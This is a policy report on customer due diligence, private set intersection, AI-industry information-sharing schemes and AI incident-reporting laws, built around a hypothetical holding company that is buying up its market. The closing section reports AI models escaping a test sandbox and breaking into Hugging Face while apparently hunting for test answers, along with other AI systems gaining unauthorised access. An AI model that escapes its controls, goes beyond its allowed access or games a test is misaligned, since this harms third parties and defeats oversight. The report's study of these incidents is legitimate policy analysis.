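Banks have the most experience with this. Their procedures are called "know your customer", and most national versions follow a recommendation of the Financial Action Task Force, an international standard-setter, according to Moody's *KYC in context*. A US bank collects and verifies a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank identifies its owners under the 25% rule. The bank must also understand what the account is for, watch for suspicious transactions and keep the required records for at least five years. The US Treasury originally estimated that the ownership rule would cover about 8 million new accounts a year, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

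The US government has been relaxing parts of the ownership rule. Banks used to repeat the ownership check whenever a corporate customer opened another account. Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026) explains that since February 13, 2026, they have had to check only when the customer opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. A proposal of November 17 would make this permanent and let banks get ownership data from third parties if the customer certifies it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. These changes would not hide the 12 subsidiaries, because each is a separate customer with its own first account.

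The same proposal would no longer let an owner give an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). That could exclude business owners who pay US taxes but aren't eligible for a Social Security number.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar checks for AI computing. A cloud company would ask its largest AI customers what they wanted the computing power for and whether they were subletting it. Cloud companies would also warn one another about attempts to evade the checks. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a broader rule requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would have to collect data including each customer's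 source of payment, network addresses and beneficial owners.

That proposal has not been enacted, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It was still unfinished in May 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and has an interest in seeing the rule pass. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. Even if finished, the rule would not cover US customers.

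For advanced chips, however, ownership checks are already in force. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes US guidance from May that applies the licence requirement to subsidiaries of companies based in China and other restricted countries, wherever they operate. A rule dated November 19 extends licensing to rented computing power. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses covered chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. The rule also covers affiliates whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant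 Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The November rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, and that Congress hasn't passed the bill. Even if the rule does survive, it is about keeping computing power from particular countries and doesn't require an AI provider to work out which of its ordinary customers share an owner.

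Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes a serious case against extending bank-style checks to ordinary AI use. It puts the annual cost of US bank reporting at $59 billion, for 28 million reports and only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That is about one investigation per 100,000 reports, though the figure leaves out other agencies that use them. The essay also argues that honest customers will answer truthfully while criminals will lie, or spread their work across providers and their own hardware. It does accept checks for customers who get early access to the most capable systems.

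A criminal is likely to lie about ownership, but the holding company has broken no law and might name its parent company if a provider asked. Ownership questions could therefore work better against lawful concentration than against crime. However, thousands of businesses that are not concentrating anything would also have to answer them.

### Matching lists without revealing them

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without handing over their customer lists. Google deployed a version to measure how often advertising led to sales, as Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe in *On Deploying Secure Computing*.

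*Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) sets out the basic procedure. The two companies agree on a way of hashing identifiers into numbers and on a very large prime number. Each company also picks a secret number, *a* for the first and *b* for the second. The first company hashes every registration number on its list, raises each result *h* to the power *a*, divides by the prime and keeps only the remainder. The second does the same with *b*. They exchange the results, and each raises what it has received to its own secret power. The second company sends its results back so that the first can compare the two lists. An identifier that both companies hold gives the same final number, because

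(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*.

Suppose, for example, that the prime is 47, provider A's secret power is 3 and the cloud host's is 5. A has two customers, whose registration numbers hash to 2 and 3. The host also has two, whose numbers hash to 2 and 4. Each company raises its hashes to its secret power and sends the other the remainders after division by 47, so A sends 8 and 27 and the host sends 32 and 37. Each then raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and takes the remainders again. The host gets 9 and 42, and A gets 9 and 34. Only 9 appears on both lists, so the companies share one customer.

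With a prime this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent structure. Their security depends on the assumption that an eavesdropper who sees a number raised to *a*, and the same number raised to *b*, cannot tell that number raised to *ab* from a random one. *DP-PSI* (2022) states this assumption formally.

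Guessable identifiers remain a weakness despite the mathematics. If the companies exchanged plain hashes, an ordinary computer could quickly try all 100 million possible eight-digit company numbers and decode the list. The secret powers prevent an outsider from doing this. But a dishonest participant can add every company in a public register to its own list, and the matches will reveal the other side's customers. The companies can limit the length of the lists or demand proof that each entry is a real customer, which makes the exchange slower and more expensive.

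The basic method also finds only exact matches. "Northern Grid Software Ltd" and "Northern Grid Software Limited" produce unrelated hashes, as do a company number and the same number with a zero missing. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* proposes a different kind of hash that tends to give similar entries the same value. This matches some misspelled names, but it can also link records of two different companies with similar names.

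Even a perfect match reveals that a particular business is a customer of both companies, which is sensitive information. *DP-PSI* therefore proposes protecting the list of matches as well. The list also won't be very useful if it covers every customer, since many ordinary businesses use two AI services. The method works best when each company submits a short list of customers it already has reason to worry about, but nobody has put the holding company on such a list.

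### How many matches are false

Harmful parties are rare, so even a good linkage rule will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 200 of 5 million accounts belong to parties of interest. A rule that flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest would flag 180 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. About 3.5% of the flagged accounts would belong to parties of interest.

A second check greatly increases the share of matches that are correct if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true matches and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 144 true matches and about 50 false ones, so roughly three in four are now correct. But the two checks together miss 56 of the 200 parties.

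| | Parties of interest | Unrelated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 4,999,800 |
| After the first rule | 180 | about 5,000 |
| After an independent second check | 144 | about 50 |

Independence is hard to achieve. Hundreds of small companies may use the address of the agent who registered them, and many will have given the agent's phone number too, so a second check on phone numbers would repeat many of the false matches from a first check on addresses. If the second check let through half of the false matches instead of 1%, about 2,500 innocent accounts would remain alongside the 144.

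A provider's reviewers might read the confidential plans of the 5,000 people or businesses wrongly flagged at first, ask them for a passport or suspend accounts they need for work. Reviewing all 5,180 files at an hour each would occupy about three people for a year, so a company would be tempted to automate the decision. The 50 still wrongly flagged after the second check are worse off, because two systems appear to agree about them. If providers also share their conclusions, an innocent business could lose several services at once.

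Appeals correct some mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. These figures cover bans of every kind, and most banned users never appealed, so we can't work out from them how often linkage goes wrong. The reversals do suggest that a provider shouldn't ban anyone on a first match alone. Someone banned only for sharing an address with another person would also need to know that this was the reason, or they could hardly contest the ban.

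### Finding the 12 subsidiaries

Provider A may be able to link the subsidiaries on its own. If the parent company's technical staff opened all 12 accounts from one office, the shared network addresses and devices would probably link them. If local managers opened the accounts, A might link them only into three groups of four, or not link them at all.

If A and the cloud host used private set intersection to compare registration numbers and found all 12 subsidiaries on both lists, they would confirm 12 shared customers without learning that the 12 were related. The host's invoices would show the connection if the parent company pays them. But the host would then have to disclose the parent's name as well as the matches, which the law may or may not allow.

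A search by owner would work if the founder holds 60% and all three countries let A see their registers. If one country refuses, A misses four subsidiaries and finds only eight of the 12 purchases. Random errors would have a similar effect. If the two checks in the example above kept each subsidiary's account with a probability of 72% (90% of 80%), A would find between eight and nine purchases on average.

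Suppose A links all 12 accounts at the end of the third year. It has a complete set of customer names and invoices, but it has already deleted nearly all of the valuations. A bank that served all the subsidiaries would be better placed, since it would still have the ownership records and payments for the whole period. But the bank's monitoring is designed to find dirty money, and $40 million from a legitimate company for a software business would give the bank little reason to look further.

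## Sharing information between AI companies

Provider A cannot learn about the cloud host's accounts by searching its own, so companies have to tell one another what they know. AI companies' arrangements for doing this are recent, and the most developed one dates from March 2025. Its designers had hackers and weapons in mind, so it may be of little use against a company that is simply buying its competitors.

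Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of risk information among companies or with government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes it from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Near misses and early warning signs often don't meet those criteria, and the Forum argues that voluntary channels suit them better.

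### Setting up an exchange

The founders of an exchange first decide who may join. A handful of companies whose security staff know one another can share sensitive details with little fear of a leak. But someone can evade a small exchange by using a company that doesn't belong to it.

Exchanges also have to define what members may send. A warning might contain a technical clue such as a network address, a description of a method such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or a customer's name. Names are the most useful for linking activity across companies, but they carry the greatest legal risk, so most exchanges prefer clues and methods. Rules on use prohibit recipients from exploiting a rival's warning commercially, for example by approaching the customer it describes. A neutral body, usually a non-profit or a government agency, runs the channel and controls access.

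A company that receives a warning searches its own records and decides whether anyone has broken its rules. For example, a private tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to the account producing political posts for Kenya. Voluntary schemes generally don't oblige the recipient to act or to tell the sender what it found, so the sender may never learn whether its suspicion was right.

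### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. Lawyers and technical experts from the firms had spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum built the channel for sharing information and wrote the protocols, aiming to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

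Members may send three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" include jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. A warning might describe a suspected attacker or a method of attack. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

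The definition of threats covers only threats to AI models, whereas most of the cases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's public reports involve people using a model to harm someone else. A propaganda writer who uses a paid account and ordinary prompts doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories. The Forum may interpret the definition more loosely in practice. Before the agreement, it tried out briefings based on its members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports, and alerted researchers at the other firms.

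Recipients may use the information for nine purposes:

- detecting threats and building intelligence about attackers
- developing safer models, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorized access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems

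The Forum limits each of these to safety and security. A firm could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to strengthen its own filters, but not to make its model better at selling insurance.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the first-year results of its information-sharing agreement promising in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026). It reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this led to concrete improvements at member firms. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

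Outsiders can't check this, because neither the February update nor the May brief gives the number of warnings, names a firm that sent or received one, or describes a case from start to finish. The Forum has not said how quickly recipients respond, or whether any has closed an account because of a warning. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a jailbreak before every firm has fixed it would help attackers. But a yearly count of warnings and the actions that followed wouldn't reveal any jailbreaks, and other schemes publish such figures.

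The best-documented use of the channel is to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy AI models' outputs. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to protect their models in this way, hoping to recognise attempts sooner, identify who was responsible and block those users. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the work said that uncertainty about competition law was limiting what the companies shared.

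Copying a model fits the agreement reasonably well, since someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names is gaining unauthorized access. The labs also warn that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But copying also costs the labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an estimate attributed to US officials. The episode therefore shows that rivals can cooperate against a party whose activity is spread across all of them when each has something to lose, but AI companies don't lose money when a customer buys up a market.

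The Frontier Model Forum plans to test sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and is exploring exchanges with governments. It told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### Gold Eagle and the proposed centers

In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a coordination group for software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems discover. President Trump had ordered its creation in June. AI developers and companies that run essential services, such as banks and utilities, can submit the flaws they find. Engineers from government and industry then confirm the flaws are real and decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Part of the group's purpose is to stop several organisations from scanning for the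 same flaw.

The White House (2026) announced at Gold Eagle's launch that the group had already begun taking in vulnerability reports. It notifies software makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the group coordinates repairs but does not order anyone to make them.

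The White House would not name the companies involved in Gold Eagle, though its cyber director said they included developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not initially settled in public who would run the group from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, Wiley was describing joint management by the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought that Gold Eagle could help organisations choose which flaws to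 patch first.

An older idea is an AI information sharing and analysis center. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have long used such centers to exchange security warnings within their own industries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI center in July 2025, partly to help companies act against copying. There is no public sign that it has opened.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI threat fusion center to combine what the government and companies know. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow, then let it restore them at the end of the month. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared set of facts and invented the rules as they went along. She expects the next such dispute to concern biology, where much of what the government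 knows about hostile actors is classified and there is no established channel to the AI companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly proposed a single federal hub for information about AI risks, but neither body exists yet.

The companies are also making smaller arrangements. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reported that the two companies were also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Neither would keep the other's data afterwards, so the tests could expose flaws in the models but would not add to either company's customer records.

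In August, more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by the chip company NVIDIA published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. It would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, including failed attempts by AI agents to reach something they shouldn't. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes draft principles under which no single vendor would control the findings.

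| Scheme | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Operating since 2025 among six firms |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities found with AI | Operating since July 2026 |
| AI information sharing and analysis center | Security threats to AI, including copying | Called for in July 2025; no public sign of operation |
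| AI threat fusion center | Misuse of dangerous capabilities, combining government and company knowledge | Proposal from July 2026 |
| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft principles in August 2026 |

### How much companies share

The best outside evidence comes from *FLARE-AI*, in which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to reports of flaws in AI models. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when competitors' models could have the same flaw.

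This matters because some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. A researcher who finds one has to notify each company separately, through forms that ask for different things. OpenAI's form on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while one run by the security organisation MITRE has 53. A researcher who gives up after the first form leaves the other companies exposed. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a report for every developer the researcher selects. Because the researcher sends the reports, the tool works even if developers are reluctant to share information with each other.

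The study examined forms and published policies, so it could have missed flaws being shared confidentially among the Forum's members. The consultations also took place only a few months after the agreement, between June and August 2025. Still, one of the experts came from the Forum and nine from AI developers, so the researchers had a fair chance of hearing about routine sharing if there had been much of it.

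Companies' written commitments are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

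Those totals cover all of risk management, so they don't measure how much companies share. But most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for new kinds of risk, because their policies concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's agreement names many of the same dangers. If a company looks only for those, it won't have information about other risks to share, whatever an agreement permits. However, companies may do more than their written policies promise.

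The expert panel that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked more information sharing between AI companies near the top for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### Three older schemes

The US government has run an exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. It lets participants' computers exchange signs of cyberattacks, such as the network addresses attackers use, in a standard format and at no charge. A 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing this information.

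In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the program had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, a drop of 56%. The number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. One reason was that a major federal contributor had stopped sending data because of security concerns. The inspector general also found that the agency in charge had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Earlier audits had found that many indicators arrived without enough context for anyone to act on them. For example, a list of suspicious addresses is of limited use to a security team that doesn't know what the addresses did.

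The liability protection was due to expire in September 2025 and, after several extensions, now runs only until December 11, 2026. Companies deciding whether to submit flaws to Gold Eagle depend partly on the same law, and they can't be sure it will protect them after that. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

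Lantern, a child safety programme, has a better record. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance of more than 60 companies, launched it in 2023 because people who abuse children often meet them on one platform and move them to another. A participating company uploads a signal, such as an email address or username connected with abuse. Other participants check it against their own accounts and investigate any match under their own rules. A signal is only a lead, so nobody should close an account based on it alone.

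In the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses it had removed for containing abuse material. Meta investigated them and took down more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. Since its launch, Lantern has carried more than two million signals and supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions, according to Potapov of the Tech Coalition in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*. One signal can lead to several actions, and many lead to none. The totals also don't show how many actions were mistakes.

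A company that receives a signal through Lantern knows what to look for and what to do if it finds it, because child abuse is illegal almost everywhere and every participant forbids it. AI companies watching for concentrations of power would not have this advantage.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets US financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank registers each year with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, and checks that the other bank has registered too before sharing anything. It can then ask the other bank, for example, where a customer's money came from. A legal safe harbour protects both banks from lawsuits over the sharing if they keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes.

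Roughly 7,000 institutions have registered, far fewer than could. Registered banks don't have to answer requests, and answering takes staff time for another bank's problem. But the method avoids the flood of data that made Automated Indicator Sharing hard to use, because a bank asks only when it already has a reason, and only the banks that dealt with the customer need to reply. Archegos's banks, though, could hardly have used it to add up their client's positions, because they were worried about losses and had no suspicion of laundering.

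### A warning about the holding company

Suppose provider A belongs to the Forum and has linked all 12 subsidiaries. It wants to ask the cloud host whether the same group is also its customer. The host could easily be a Forum member too, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all are.

A would struggle to find a category for the warning. The subsidiaries haven't exploited a flaw in A's model. They opened their accounts properly and paid their bills, so they are no threat to it. Valuing a software company is a capability that A advertises. Even if A sent the warning, the host could use it only for safety and security, which don't normally cover market share.

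The other schemes fit this case no better. Gold Eagle might well take an interest in these 12 firms because they maintain software for electricity grids, and the firms could expect a notice if an AI system found a flaw in that software. But Gold Eagle's reports cover flaws in code, not who owns a firm. A bank could use section 314(b) only if it suspected money laundering. SAFE would want to know if one of the holding company's AI agents broke into a competitor's files, but the company has no need to do that.

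Limits on membership would leave gaps even if the categories of shared information were wider. The lobbying firm knows the client's name and what the regulators decided, but it couldn't join the Forum because it doesn't develop AI models. No exchange could supply the target list or the running tally of market share, because they exist only on the holding company's servers.

### How wide the scope should be

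The Forum has deliberately kept the scope of sharing narrow. It argues that a short list of risks brings together the teams working on those risks and gives them information they can use. With a vague mandate, members would share too much low-value information, and important warnings would fail to reach the right person. Members also have to trust one another, and they will stop contributing if they fear that sharing could lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a customer. The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing supports the point about low-value information, though its participants left for other reasons too.

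The problem would be much worse for company purchases. If each of the six members reported 1,000 customers a month who had asked for help valuing an acquisition, each member would receive 60,000 notices a year from the other five, nearly all about ordinary deals. Customers would also have good reason to object, because each notice would reveal a planned purchase to large technology companies, some of which buy many smaller firms themselves.

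One argument for a wider scope is that some harms fall outside the listed threats. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that Microsoft's testing agreements with the British and American governments don't appear to treat extremism as a distinct threat. Hersman expects arrangements built for cyberattacks to fail when the next danger is biological. Potapov describes chains of misuse in which someone writes a manipulative script with one company's tool, clones a voice with another's and makes false evidence with a third's. Each company sees only one step, so an exchange that accepts only what a single member already recognises as dangerous will miss the chain.

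A slow concentration of power is an extreme case of this, and members who wait for one of them to find something alarming could wait forever. Legislation now before Congress would not change this. According to Kitson, the proposal by Senators Banks and Schiff to protect sharing between AI companies covers biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

A wider agreement would need a threshold for warnings, and the example shows that choosing one is hard. The holding company makes four purchases a year, so a rule that allowed a warning after five in a year would never apply to it. A threshold of three would catch it in the first year, along with many harmless companies that buy up dental practices or car washes. Counting over three years would help, but providers delete most prompts within 30 days, so a member would have to keep its own tally of customers' deals, which is itself a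 sensitive record.

The banks' method looks more promising than a general feed of notices. A provider that had already linked several subsidiaries could ask the other members whether they also serve companies owned by the same parent. The provider would send no prompts, and a member with no such customers would learn only that a rival had asked. The answer might confirm that the group also negotiates through the cloud host. It wouldn't establish whether 45% of the market is too much, which an AI company has neither the authority nor the expertise to decide.

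The Forum's argument is therefore a good reason to keep warnings about acquisitions out of its own channel, where they would crowd out warnings about jailbreaks and weapons, but a weaker reason to have no channel for them at all. Rival AI companies are also poor recipients for these warnings, because they could only close the account, and the holding company would then take its valuation work to another provider.

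## Mandatory reporting to authorities

A public authority can do more with a warning than an AI company can, because it may have the power to question a buyer or block a purchase. Several governments now require AI developers to report certain events. Lawmakers wrote these rules with deaths, cyberattacks and models escaping human control in mind, so the rules offer little help with a company that grows through ordinary purchases. Banks have had a broader reporting duty for decades, and their experience shows how such a duty works when an authority receives millions of reports a year.

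### The parts of a reporting duty

Drafters of a reporting duty must decide who has to report, what triggers the duty, how long the reporter has, and which authority receives the report. Someone must also decide whether that authority will combine reports from different companies. If it files each report separately, it will miss patterns that span several companies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the contents of a report matter too. California's form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to identify the customer, so two developers could report incidents involving the same customer without giving the state a way to connect them.

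### Three laws compared

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
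- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these, which covers deception, can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk means that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

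New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's almost word for word, but the deadlines differ. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours. That period starts when developers conclude that an incident has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has, so they can't gain time by delaying their conclusion.

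The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In California, by contrast, a single death generally counts only if the developer lost control of the model or someone tampered with its weights.

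A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies the EU reporting deadlines. Once a provider learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the Code, providers should also consider sources beyond their own logs, such as police and media reports, and make it easier for operators and users to report problems. This could help providers learn of complaints that now stop at the operator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, but Meta refused and must show another way that it complies with the Act. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) listed no serious-incident reporting framework for Meta.

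| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
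| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Combining reports | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027; the state may pass reports to other agencies | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028; the office may pass reports to other agencies | The AI Office receives reports from all covered providers |
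| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 penalizes only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under that law if it doesn't. None of the three laws requires the authorities to combine their reports with those from the other two jurisdictions.

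The EU has a separate incident-reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep an electricity grid safe. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as these to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them to August 2, 2028. Until then, the reporting duty covers few systems. The postponement doesn't affect the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

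### Federal bills and state law

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a way to track AI incidents that companies reported voluntarily, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced models for use in a testing programme. Congress hasn't passed it.

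Attempts to override state laws have also stalled in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A House bill introduced that September, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would suspend much state regulation of AI. Any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

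President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. In autumn 2026, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a voluntary statement of principles with the president, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

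California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports.

### An incident that California's law missed

No authority appears to have published the number of AI incident reports it has received. California's first yearly summary is due from January 1, 2027. It could show no incidents, because the best-known case of 2026 probably didn't have to be reported.

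In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI believes they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Until then, Hugging Face didn't know where the attack came from, and OpenAI, which held the test records, didn't know its models had attacked another company.

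KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why SB 53 didn't require a report. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is weaker, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A lawyer could argue that breaking out of the test environment subverted OpenAI's controls, but would also have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code comes closer to covering the case because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

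OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. California's attorney general nevertheless resorted to a subpoena for information about this and other incidents, and sued the company in November. Mission Local reported that Anthropic's and Meta's systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and that Reuters had linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May.

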